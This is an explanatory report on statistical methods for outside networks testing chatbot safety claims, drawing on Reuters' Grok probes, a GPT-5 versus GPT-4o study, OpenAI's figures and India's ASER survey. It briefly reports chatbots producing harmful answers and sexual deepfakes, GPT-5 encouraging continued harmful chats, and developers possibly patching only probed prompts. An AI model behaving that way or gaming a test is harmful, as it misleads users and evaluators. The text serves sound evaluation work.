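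Reuters could not tell whether the rate had fallen because of a change to the model, a change of policy, or chance. A standard test gives some idea of how far chance could account for it. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two failure rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of requests, and *r* the rate for both batches combined, then

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

The further *z* is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance. Researchers conventionally look for a value of about 2, and here it is 1.6. If Grok's true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

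Even that calculation is generous, because it treats every request as independent, though some were follow-ups in the same conversation. The reporters also had no fixed script for testing Grok, so the second batch of requests may have been easier or harder than the first. The second batch came five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so it was not a surprise to the company. X and its AI developer, xAI, did not respond when Reuters asked what they had changed in between, and xAI answered the agency's detailed questions only with the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies."

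Grok's failures to comply were also hard to interpret. Only seven replies called a request inappropriate. In other cases the reporters got no response, a generic error message, or a picture of a different, apparently computer-generated person. An error message counts as a success if the claim is that users cannot get such pictures, but not if the claim is that the product recognises and refuses abusive requests, because the servers might have been busy. Testers need to decide how to score these cases before they start.

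A network should test competing chatbots with similar requests, as Reuters did. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI could hardly argue that the requests were too subtle for a chatbot to catch.

Other outsiders investigated Grok by different methods, and readers can easily mistake their results for the same kind of figure. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports a think tank's analysis of what users had made with Grok in mid-January, most of which showed nudity or sexual activity. That share could be high even if Grok refused most sexual requests, provided users asked for little else. In June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), the magazine *Wired* found dozens of fake sexual images of celebrities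 and an American politician on Grok's website. This is good evidence that the site was still hosting such images, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and the images may not have been new. By November, two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports.

### Was GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o?

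For its report *The Illusion of AI Safety* (October 2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched that August, and its predecessor, GPT-4o. It sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* treats the result as conclusive, and MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises it as "significantly more harmful responses".

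The difference between the totals is not statistically significant. Treating them as two independent samples gives a *z* of about 1.4, and two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it, so GPT-5 may well have been worse, but the totals don't establish that it was.

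If both models received the same 120 prompts, as the reports of the study suggest, there is a better test. Some prompts will draw a harmful answer from almost any model and others from almost none, and neither kind helps to tell the two apart. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores them. It counts only the prompts on which the models differed. Let *b* be the number on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and *c* the number on which only GPT-4o did. Then

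*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

The totals fix *b* − *c* at 11 (63 − 52) but leave *b* + *c* unknown. Suppose GPT-5 failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 more. Then *b* is 11, *c* is 0, and *z* is 3.3, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If instead the models never failed on the same prompt, *b* is 63, *c* is 52, and *z* is 1.0. The result would pass the conventional test if the models differed on no more than about 25 to 30 prompts. Anyone with the prompt-by-prompt results could quickly check this, so a network should always publish them, or at least the four totals the test requires.

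A second measure in the study produced a difference far too large to be chance. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers and GPT-4o in 9%. This is the Center's firmest result, but it concerns the behaviour whose harm is hardest to judge. For example, one answer that the Center reproduces in its work on OpenAI's reporting tool ends by offering a gentler weight-loss plan than the user had asked for. Such an offer could keep a vulnerable person talking about dieting, or it could steer them away from something worse.

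OpenAI objected that the Center had used the API, which lacks some of the protections of the ChatGPT website and app. It also said the study did not reflect changes made in early October, including an updated model and a system for sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

The first objection is valid against any claim about what ChatGPT's users see, but it is weaker against the comparison between the two models. If the Center tested both through the API, both lacked the protections, and this would explain GPT-5's worse result only if the protections would have helped GPT-5 more. The second objection is also accurate, but the update came out on 3 October, some eight weeks after the launch, so it does not make a finding about GPT-5 in August and September false. There would have been less to argue about if the Center's headline had named the version and the dates.

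### OpenAI's missing "before"

OpenAI published its own figures for the October update less than two weeks after the Center's report. They don't contradict the report, although they seem to, because GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better after the update. OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o and with the August version of GPT-5. The Center compared the August version with GPT-4o, the one pairing OpenAI left out of its announcement.

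Judging by OpenAI's figures, the August version may have given more undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o did. OpenAI estimates that the update gave 65% fewer such answers than the August version, and clinicians found that it gave 52% fewer than GPT-4o. If both percentages described the same conversations, the August version would have given about 1.4 times as many undesired answers as GPT-4o (0.48 divided by 0.35). They describe different conversations, so this is only weak evidence.

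The headline figure of 65–80% comes from only one of OpenAI's three measurements:

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real conversations, compared with August | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers on a hard automated test, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
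| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on real conversations. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in roughly one message in 10,000, so finding enough of them requires an enormous store of private chats and an automatic system to search it. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably when events are this rare.

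Better access would not solve one problem with the automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models were handling badly. A new model would probably do better on those cases even if it were no better overall, because it would make different mistakes. This could account for part of the rise from 27% to 92%. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The selection of cases would not explain the improvement in real conversations, or all of the improvement that the clinicians saw.

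The addendum also shows why a claim has to name a behaviour, since calling the model "safer" would have been false for a few rows in OpenAI's tables. Most scores rose, but the score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of invented answers on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

An outsider who read the announcement on the day it appeared could have put a set of probes to the new ChatGPT and measured how often it gave a bad answer. That would have been worth doing, but it would not have tested the claim. The reduction is

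1 − (failure rate after ÷ failure rate before),

and the earlier version had been out of service for 24 days. Suppose volunteers found a failure rate of 7%. This would fit a 65% reduction if the old rate had been 20%, and no reduction at all if it had been 7%. Sometimes a developer keeps an old model available through the API, but this preserves only the model, and OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT included the routing of conversations as well.

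The Center had unintentionally collected something close to a baseline, because it had sent prompts on some of the same subjects to GPT-5 before the update. If a 65% reduction applied to those prompts, the number of harmful answers should have fallen from 63 to about 22. Anyone could have checked this by sending the 120 prompts again and counting the harmful answers. However, OpenAI could reasonably have objected to even a clear result, because the Center had tested the API and the company's claim was about ChatGPT. The prompts were also much more provocative than most conversations, so an improvement in everyday use might not fully carry over to them.

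A network has to collect baselines before it knows which claims it will test. It could run a fixed set of probes on each product every month, covering the subjects on which developers most often make promises. When a company announced an improvement, the network would already have earlier results for comparison. Testing several companies' products each month would also help it detect changes in scoring. If failure rates fell for all the products in the same month, the most likely explanation would be that the scorers had become more lenient.

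Without such records, the public will depend on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools evolve. In 2026 it also described adding "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, so the October version is now itself a baseline for later comparisons.

### Why two tests disagree

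When a network's failure rate differs from a developer's, there are many possible explanations that involve no dishonesty:

- **The product was different.** Steel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's app resisted their attacks better than its API did. But the app was mostly serving a different model, so they could not tell whether the app's extra protections deserved the credit.
- **The version was different**, as OpenAI said of the Center's study.
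- **The questions were harder or easier.** OpenAI's own results for the same update vary widely between real conversations and its hard test sets.
- **The users were different.** In the Canadian audit, one of Google's models was markedly harder to manipulate in French than in English.
- **The scorers had different standards.** The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so two careful panels could report different failure rates for the same answers.
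- **Chance.** Besides the luck of which prompts testers choose, chatbots have randomness built in, and the same prompt can get a good answer in the morning and a bad one in the afternoon.

Other explanations are less innocent. A developer might publish only the tests that went well, or train its model on the questions. After a journalist asks for comment, the developer might fix only the journalist's examples, so repeating the same probes would make the product look much better than it is.

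Outsiders also have an incentive to exaggerate, because a newspaper or campaign group gets more attention for an alarming figure than for a reassuring one. It could try hundreds of prompts and report only the ones that produced harmful answers, or widen its definition of "harmful" after reading the answers. The Center used its findings to call for action by European regulators. That is a good reason to want the prompts and scoring rules published, though it is not evidence that the Center did either of these things.

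The developer and the network should start with the checks that take the least work. They can compare products, versions and dates without running any tests. Then each can score a sample of the other's recorded answers, which shows how much of the gap between their results comes from different scoring standards. If a gap remains, they can ask the same questions again under different supervision, as Singh and Berg did in Madhya Pradesh. For this last step, the developer must either share its questions or agree to run the network's. A company that refuses both may have a sound reason, such as keeping its test questions out of future training data, but it cannot then expect readers to accept that the outsiders' questions caused the gap.

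## Drawing the sample

Once a network has a claim that a test could contradict, it has to decide which requests to send and how many. The Reuters reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote their own requests, so their percentages apply only to those requests. To generalize to a wider set, testers have to draw a random sample from it. ASER has drawn random samples on a small budget since 2005, with some loss of accuracy.

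### How ASER picks 600 households

ASER Centre aims to survey 600 households in each rural district. It draws 30 villages from the district's census list, and volunteers then choose 20 households in each village. Drawing all 600 households directly would require a reliable list of every household in the district and send volunteers to hundreds of villages to visit one or two homes in each.

Volunteers visit 20 households in each selected village, whatever its size. If every village had the same chance of selection, a household in a village of 100 households would be ten times as likely to be surveyed as one in a village of 1,000. ASER Centre therefore makes a village's chance of selection proportional to its number of households. The *Annual Status of Education Report 2024* describes the procedure. Staff go down the list of villages, keeping a running total of households, and divide the district's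 total by 30 to get an interval. They pick a random starting number within the first interval, then move through the running total one interval at a time, selecting the village that each number falls in. Larger villages take up more of the running total, so they are more likely to be selected.

If the district has *M* households and a village has *Mᵢ*, the chance that a household in that village enters the survey is

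(30 × *Mᵢ*/*M*) × (20/*Mᵢ*) = 600/*M*.

A household's overall chance of selection doesn't depend on the size of its village. In a district of 60,000 households, a village of 100 households has a 5% chance of selection, and each of its households then has a 20% chance. A village of 400 has a 20% chance, and each of its households then has a 5% chance. The overall chance for a household is 1% in both cases.

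In practice the chances are only roughly equal. The village list still comes from the 2011 census, so households in a village that has doubled in size since then have half the chance they should have. Families have also become smaller. The number of children in the survey fell by about 30% between 2006 and 2018, and since 2022 volunteers have skipped homes without children and continued until they have 20 homes with children. They therefore knock on more doors in some villages than in others, which raises the chance of selection there. They record every door they try, and ASER Centre uses these records to weight the results.

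### What clustering costs

Children in the same village often share a school and have parents with similar incomes, so the twentieth household in a village adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample of the same size:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

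Here *m* is the cluster size, which for ASER is the number of households per village, and *ρ* measures how similar the members of a cluster are, from 0 if neighbours are no more alike than any two households in the district to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent households that would provide the same information.

With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so 600 households give the same precision as 125 independent households. If half of all children can read a passage, the survey's 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 600 independent households.

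The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and survey organisers often assume a lower one. ASER Centre's calculation implies a design effect of about three, which gives a margin of 7 points. For its 2025 survey in 11 countries, the PAL Network assumed a *ρ* of 0.07 (*Technical Sampling Report*, 2026). With 20 households per area, that makes the design effect 2.33, and a sample of 600 households would have a margin of about 6 points.

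Ramaswami and Wadhwa, in *Survey Design and Precision of ASER Estimates*, calculated the precision ASER achieved in seven states. State averages were accurate to within 5% of the estimate, and district averages to within 8–18%. In Himachal Pradesh, 85% of children in grades 3 to 5 could read a first-grade text, so the state's margin of 2.25% is about 2 percentage points either way. In Assam the figure was 66%, and the average district margin of 17% is roughly 11 points. A district there could appear well above or below the state average by chance alone. ASER Centre now also groups districts into larger divisions, and in 2024 the average margin for reading in grades 6 to 8 was 3.3% for states and 7.3% for divisions. None of these margins accounts for uneven work by partner organisations, which Johnson and Parrado found to be a bigger source of noise than sampling.

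Adding villages improves precision more than adding households to the same villages. Ramaswami and Wadhwa compared two ways of enlarging a district's sample by about a third. In Assam, the average district margin for reading in grades 3 to 5 was 18.8%. Ten more villages would have cut it to 16.2%, while seven more households in each existing village would have cut it only to 17.8%. But adding villages requires more travel, and surveying another household in a village the volunteers have already reached costs almost nothing. Surveying 20 households in each of 30 villages is a compromise between precision and cost.

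### From villages to prompts

A network could choose its probes in stages too: language and country, then account type, topic, prompt, and finally repeated runs of the same prompt. There are few enough languages, countries and account types that it could test all those a claim covers, as ASER tries to visit every rural district. Within each combination, it would draw prompts on the relevant topics, as ASER draws villages, and run each prompt one or more times, as ASER draws households within a village. Each run would use a fresh conversation.

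Three languages, two account types and five topics make 30 groups, so 600 probes leave only 20 for each. That might be enough to estimate an overall failure rate, but the network would learn very little about, for example, how the model handles questions about self-harm from free accounts in one language. The network has to decide in advance which groups need a separate failure rate and give those more probes.

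It also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt. Repeats are tempting because a good prompt takes time to write, translate and check, and sending it again takes seconds. But a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again, just as neighbours are likely to read at similar levels. If *ρ* within a prompt is 0.5, the same 600 probes can be worth very different amounts:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent probes |
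|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 6.5 | 92 |
| 100 | 6 | 3.5 | 171 |
| 300 | 2 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 |

Repeated runs of one prompt can never be worth more than 1/*ρ* independent probes, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs. If *ρ* is 0.5, even a million runs spread over 50 prompts would be worth no more than 100 independent probes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when AI models rated the same item repeatedly, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

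For chatbot answers, *ρ* varies with the question and the settings. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran models at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so repeating a question produced almost identical answers. It reports that treating all 6,750 runs of its 225 questions as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A network cannot assume that these values apply to its own probes, but it can get a rough estimate of *ρ* by sending each prompt in a pilot twice.

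Survey designers have a formula for the most economical number of repeats. If preparing a prompt costs *c*₁, and sending it once and scoring the answer costs *c*₂, the best number of runs per prompt is about

√[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*].

With *ρ* = 0.5, a network should run each prompt three times if preparing it costs nine times as much as running and scoring it once. If preparation costs no more than one scored run, one run is enough. Repeat runs are less cost-effective for an AI network than extra households are for ASER, because somebody has to score every answer.

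More repeats are useful when the question is about particular prompts, such as whether a chatbot reliably gives a suicide helpline number when a user asks for it in a certain way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions that could have been asked. Repeats can make the first figure as precise as needed. Any estimate of the second also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that rerunning a fixed set cannot reduce this source of error.

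Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also study how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. They use the disagreement between runs of the same task to calculate how uncertain the result is. On a coding benchmark with a budget of 1,100 answers per model configuration, their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from simple random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Safety prompts may behave differently from coding problems, but a network could try the method on its pilot data.

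Published AI tests often ignore clustering. The software paper *evalci* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors could be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had drawn an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive single answers, so the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 would be more useful, but Anthropic did not publish it. Kaur, who works at a security company's research arm, reviewed nine such documents from leading developers. They reported the exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one result, and they did not include the information about clustering needed to interpret any of the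 results.

### Replacing a third of the sample each time

ASER uses a rotating panel of villages to measure change. In each round, ASER Centre keeps 20 of a district's 30 villages and replaces the other ten. The 2024 sample had ten villages from 2018, ten from 2022 and ten new ones. Following individual children would be more precise but would cost too much.

Keeping villages helps because some are always better off than others, and a survey that draws 30 new ones may appear to find an improvement when it has only landed on richer places. If each round's estimate has variance *V*, the variance of the change between two rounds is approximately

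2*V*(1 − *fr*),

where *f* is the share of villages in both rounds and *r* is the correlation between a village's results in one round and the next. With two-thirds of the villages kept and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 40% lower than with two separate samples.

A network that tests the same products every month could likewise keep 200 of its 300 prompts and replace 100. It has an additional reason to replace some, because a developer's servers receive every prompt the network sends, and the developer could fix its product's responses to only those prompts. ASER Centre, by contrast, keeps its list of villages confidential.

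Rotation also makes this easier to detect. If the network draws old and new prompts at random from one pool, they should be equally difficult. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of the 200 old prompts and 15% of the 100 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, so the developer has probably fixed the chatbot's responses to the old prompts, deliberately or not. This check works only if the network writes the whole pool before testing begins. Otherwise, the chatbot may fail more often on the new prompts because the writers have become better at writing prompts that make it fail.

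### Testing a claim of 1%

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of a certain kind of request, and a network tests this with 600 independent probes. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the network should expect six failures, but it could easily get eight or nine by chance. Before testing, it needs to set a threshold for failures that chance would rarely reach.

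The chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* independent probes, when each fails with probability *p*, is

C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing which *k* probes fail. Adding up these chances for *n* = 600 and *p* = 0.01 gives about 8% for ten or more failures and 4% for 11 or more. Eleven is therefore the smallest number that contradicts the claim at the conventional 5% level.

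The test detects large breaches much more reliably than small ones. If the true rate is 3%, the network has about a 97% chance of seeing at least 11 failures. If it is 2%, the chance is only about 65%, so a chatbot that fails twice as often as its developer says would pass about one time in three. With 1,200 probes and the limit raised to 19 failures, the chance of detecting a 2% rate rises to about 87%.

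To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the network would have to see no more than one failure in 600 tests. Two to ten failures would neither confirm nor contradict the claim. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what its developer claims, would have one failure or none only about one time in five. A network that reported every claim it failed to contradict as confirmed would give developers a much better verdict than its evidence supports.

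These figures assume independent probes. If the network had instead sent 50 prompts 12 times each, a single prompt that always failed would produce 12 failures and appear to refute the claim. The limit of 11 would then be far too low, and the network would have to calculate a new one from the measured similarity among results from the same prompt.

A network also has to allow for the number of claims it tests. If it tested ten claims about each of five products, and every true failure rate was exactly at the limit, it would wrongly accuse a developer about twice. Retesting with new prompts before publishing an accusation is a cheap precaution, since the chance of a claim getting 11 or more failures both times would be less than 0.2%.

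Comparing two versions takes many more prompts than checking one version against a threshold. Kaur calculates that a test would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce this number, sometimes by a lot, but a small network should still be wary of promising to detect every improvement in a product that already rarely fails.

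### When no failures turn up

Sometimes a network will see no failures at all. The true rate need not be zero, and a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

If a network runs 600 probes and finds no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence, using the statistical rule of three, that the failure rate is below 0.5%. That result would support a developer's claim that the rate is at most 1%.

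A small sample is much less useful for detecting very rare failures. If a chatbot does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a network with 600 probes has a 99.4% chance of finding no failures. To put an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate, it would need about 300,000 probes with no failures. At a minute per answer, scoring them would take 5,000 hours, or around three years of full-time work. Automatic scoring would be faster, but a scorer that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the flagged answers would also include about three real failures, provided the scorer caught them.

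Failures this rare still matter because people use chatbots so much. In a billion conversations, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures. Kaur argues that when harms are rare enough, researchers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models whose weights are public. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, 74% had drawn at least one. To reduce the number of answers needed, the researchers altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers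 more common, then weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighting corrects for the alteration, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition. Someone using ChatGPT through a browser can neither alter the model nor see these probabilities.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is another reason for a network to spread its probes across many prompts.

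Another approach is to extrapolate from the prompts tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer and track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts. They could forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer could use this to anticipate problems before release. Outsiders would have to estimate each prompt's probability by sending it many times, which is costly when most prompts almost never fail. The forecast also covers only prompts like the ones in the test.

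### No list of real conversations

ASER can draw villages at random because the census lists them. A testing network has no such list, or sampling frame, of conversations with chatbots. Only the developers have the full records, and they have good privacy reasons not to share them.

A failure rate depends on the mix of prompts tested. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of prompts about medicines and 1% of prompts about cooking. If a network sends equal numbers of each, it will report a rate of 5.5%. But if real users ask about cooking 99 times as often as about medicines, they meet a failure in only 1.09% of these conversations. Both figures are correct, but the network can't calculate the second without knowing how often users ask about each topic.

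Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Kaur notes that this is unsurprising for prompts meant to imitate attackers, and that no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. Still, a perfect score on such prompts does not guarantee that a model is safe in everyday use.

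Outsiders have four main ways to find out what people ask:

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Topics that concern very large numbers of people, in many languages | The wording of a conversation, and things people would ask a chatbot but not a search engine |
| Public chat logs | Complete messages that anyone can study | People who don't use the sites that collect them, and recent changes in use |
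| Donated chats | Real conversations with the product itself, including long ones | People who won't share their chats, and the chats that donors leave out |
| User diaries | A picture of use that can start from a random sample of the public | Anything people forget or prefer not to write down |

Public logs are the easiest place to start, because they are free and realistically worded. They are also the most likely to be in a developer's training data, so a network should rewrite the messages before using them. Donated chats would probably give a better idea of long conversations, in which a chatbot may behave differently than it does when answering a single question. But people who have discussed suicide with a chatbot may be especially unlikely to donate the transcript, and many safety claims are about such conversations.

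Diaries come closest to ASER's solution. ASER had no complete list of schools, so it sampled homes and asked about the children there. A network could likewise sample people, from an electoral roll or an existing survey panel, and ask them to record what they use a chatbot for over a week. This would give reasonable weights for common topics but not for rare ones. If 1,000 people each sent 50 messages that week, and signs of psychosis or mania appeared in one message in 10,000, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, the diaries would contain about five such messages even if people recorded every message they sent.

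For most safety claims, the network will have to write its own frame. Its members could collect topics and wording from all four sources, write a pool of perhaps 3,000 prompts, and draw 300 at random. The failure rate would then apply to the whole pool, and anyone who thought the pool unfair could dispute its contents. A network should report that a chatbot failed on 3% of prompts from its pool, not that it fails in 3% of conversations. The same limit applies to the results of public broadcasters who tested how AI assistants handle the news, because they also chose their own questions.

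A developer could improve on this by publishing the share of its traffic in each of the network's topics, which wouldn't require releasing any conversations. The network could then weight its results by those shares. The developer would be supplying part of the evidence the public uses to judge it, but outsiders could at least compare its figures with those from diaries.

### Measuring a rate and hunting for a failure

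Estimating how common a failure is requires a different method from looking for any failure. To estimate a rate, the network fixes its prompts and the number of probes in advance, sends them all, and counts every result. Someone looking for a failure changes her approach after every refusal, follows up promising answers, and stops when she succeeds.

Her success rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. Each attempt depended on the ones before, so a dangerous answer on her hundredth attempt does not mean the failure rate is 1%. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what worked the first time.

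A hunt is still the better method when a single failure is enough to contradict a claim, because a skilled attacker will usually find one sooner than volunteers with a fixed list. An unsuccessful hunt can also be strong evidence of safety, depending on the attacker. In Kaur's illustration, an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones, so an unsuccessful attempt raises the odds that the product is safe ninefold. Ordinary probes would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to raise by the same factor the odds that a product's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But if the attacker breaks 90% of unsafe products and 85% of safe ones, an unsuccessful attempt raises the odds of safety by only half.

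A network that wants to draw conclusions when its testers find no weaknesses has to measure how good they are at finding them. It could include a product with a known weakness among those they attack and record how many testers find it. Estimating how often they would break an acceptably safe product is harder, because someone first has to decide which products are acceptably safe.

Volunteers working through the script will find some failures by accident, and the network should record these. It can write each one up as a fixed prompt and send it again from other accounts to see whether the failure recurs. But it should leave these prompts out of the pool for the main sample. They were selected because the product failed on them, so including them would raise the measured failure rate even if the product had not changed.

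## Writing a simple test and training many people to score it

After a network sends its probes, someone has to decide which answers are failures. If volunteers disagree about whether an answer is harmful, the failure rate depends on who read it. ASER has the same problem with its volunteers, who number about 30,000, so it trains and checks them and leaves them very little to decide.

### Four tasks, five levels

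The ASER reading test fits on one page. The Australian Council for Educational Research describes its four tasks in *The Annual Status of Education Report survey*. In the easiest, a child reads aloud any five of ten letters, and in the next, any five of ten common words. The last two tasks are to read a four-sentence passage at first-grade level and a text of eight to ten sentences at second-grade level.

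The volunteer starts with the first-grade passage. If the child reads it well enough, the next task is the second-grade text; otherwise, it is the words and, if those are also too hard, the letters. The volunteer writes down only the hardest task the child managed, so the child's level is one of five: second-grade text, first-grade passage, words, letters, or none of these.

The arithmetic test works the same way, starting with two-digit subtraction. It leaves out addition because Pratham had found that almost every child who could subtract with borrowing could also add. No child attempts more than three tasks in either subject, and ASER Centre says reading and arithmetic together take seven to eight minutes on average.

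The shortcut works because the tasks have a natural order. A child who can read a story almost certainly knows her letters, so the volunteer doesn't need to test them. Chatbots are less predictable, and one that refuses a blunt request may comply with a politer version. A network therefore can't send one prompt of medium difficulty and infer the results of the others.

ASER Centre also has to keep the test equally hard from year to year. It takes vocabulary from each state's own textbooks. Since 2010 it has also compared passages by their ratio of different words to total words, because a passage that repeats its words is easier to read. Volunteers use four versions of the test with different children. ASER Centre (2022) explains that this limits overexposure to the content, a particular risk when volunteers test children at home. ASER Centre has the test in 19 languages but does not use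 it to compare reading ability between them. A network that translates its prompts should be just as cautious about comparing results between languages, because translation can easily make a request blunter or vaguer.

### Would another examiner give the same result?

A test is reliable if a child gets the same result when the same examiner tests her again, or when a different examiner does. ASER Centre cites three studies of its tools and quotes the conclusion of the psychometrician Shaher Banu Vagh, who found "substantial reliability of decisions across repeat measurements" and "satisfactory" agreement between examiners. ASER Centre's summaries leave out the figures behind these findings, so readers can't tell whether two examiners would disagree about one child in 20 or one in four.

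Researchers also checked whether the test measures reading. Vagh compared it with measures of reading fluency adapted from the Early Grade Reading Assessment, which is used internationally. In an evaluation of one of Pratham's teaching programmes, children took the ASER test and several others, and ASER Centre calls the match between the results compelling. However, the basic test checks only whether a child can read the words aloud. ASER has tested comprehension separately in some years.

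Some educationists object to testing at home. The Indian news site Scroll.in quotes Krishna Kumar, a former director of the government body that ran the official National Achievement Survey. He pointed out in 2015 that international tests are given only in schools, where children are most used to being tested. He has a point, since ASER Centre itself describes villagers crowding round to watch. A nervous child might read worse, or a neighbour might whisper the answer. But the official tests in Madhya Pradesh were inaccurate even though children took them in familiar surroundings.

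Scoring is much easier to check in an AI testing network than in ASER. An ASER volunteer normally records only the child's level, so anyone who wants to check the result has to find the child and test her again, and by then she may have practised or be tired. A tester can save a chatbot's answer, and ten people can then score the same text.

### Training and rechecking 30,000 volunteers

ASER Centre's *Quality Control Framework* (2022) describes how instructions reach the villages. A central team of about ten people trains some 60 state staff for six days. The state staff spend five or six days training about 1,000 "master trainers", usually two per district, who then train the volunteers for two or three days. Instructions can change as they are passed along, so ASER Centre issues fixed timetables and translated manuals and sends someone from the central team to almost every state training.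 A call centre also phones the master trainers to ask, for example, how long the day's training lasted.

Trainees at every level practise the survey in a real village while a mentor watches. Candidates for master trainer also take language and mathematics tests, teach part of the manual and sit an interview. Those who do badly in the state training can still lose the job. Volunteers take a quiz, and ASER Centre expects its partner organisations to supply people who score at least 70%. The quiz covers the survey's procedures, so a good score is only weak evidence that a volunteer can tell a first-grade reader from a second-grade one.

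During the survey, each master trainer accompanies one team a day and corrects mistakes on the spot. Master trainers choose the teams that looked weakest in training. These visits are a sensible way to improve the data, but they don't measure its quality well because the master trainers see mostly weak teams, and those teams know they are being watched.

In 2008 ASER Centre therefore introduced compulsory rechecks. Before the survey, it randomly selected four villages in each district, and someone revisited them afterwards. Since 2012 state teams have also rechecked villages in one another's states, and in 2014 outside organisations did some rechecks in nine states. ASER Centre reports that in recent years its teams have monitored or rechecked more than 40% of villages. Despite these checks, Johnson and Parrado found signs of uneven work.

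### The broadcasters' test of AI assistants

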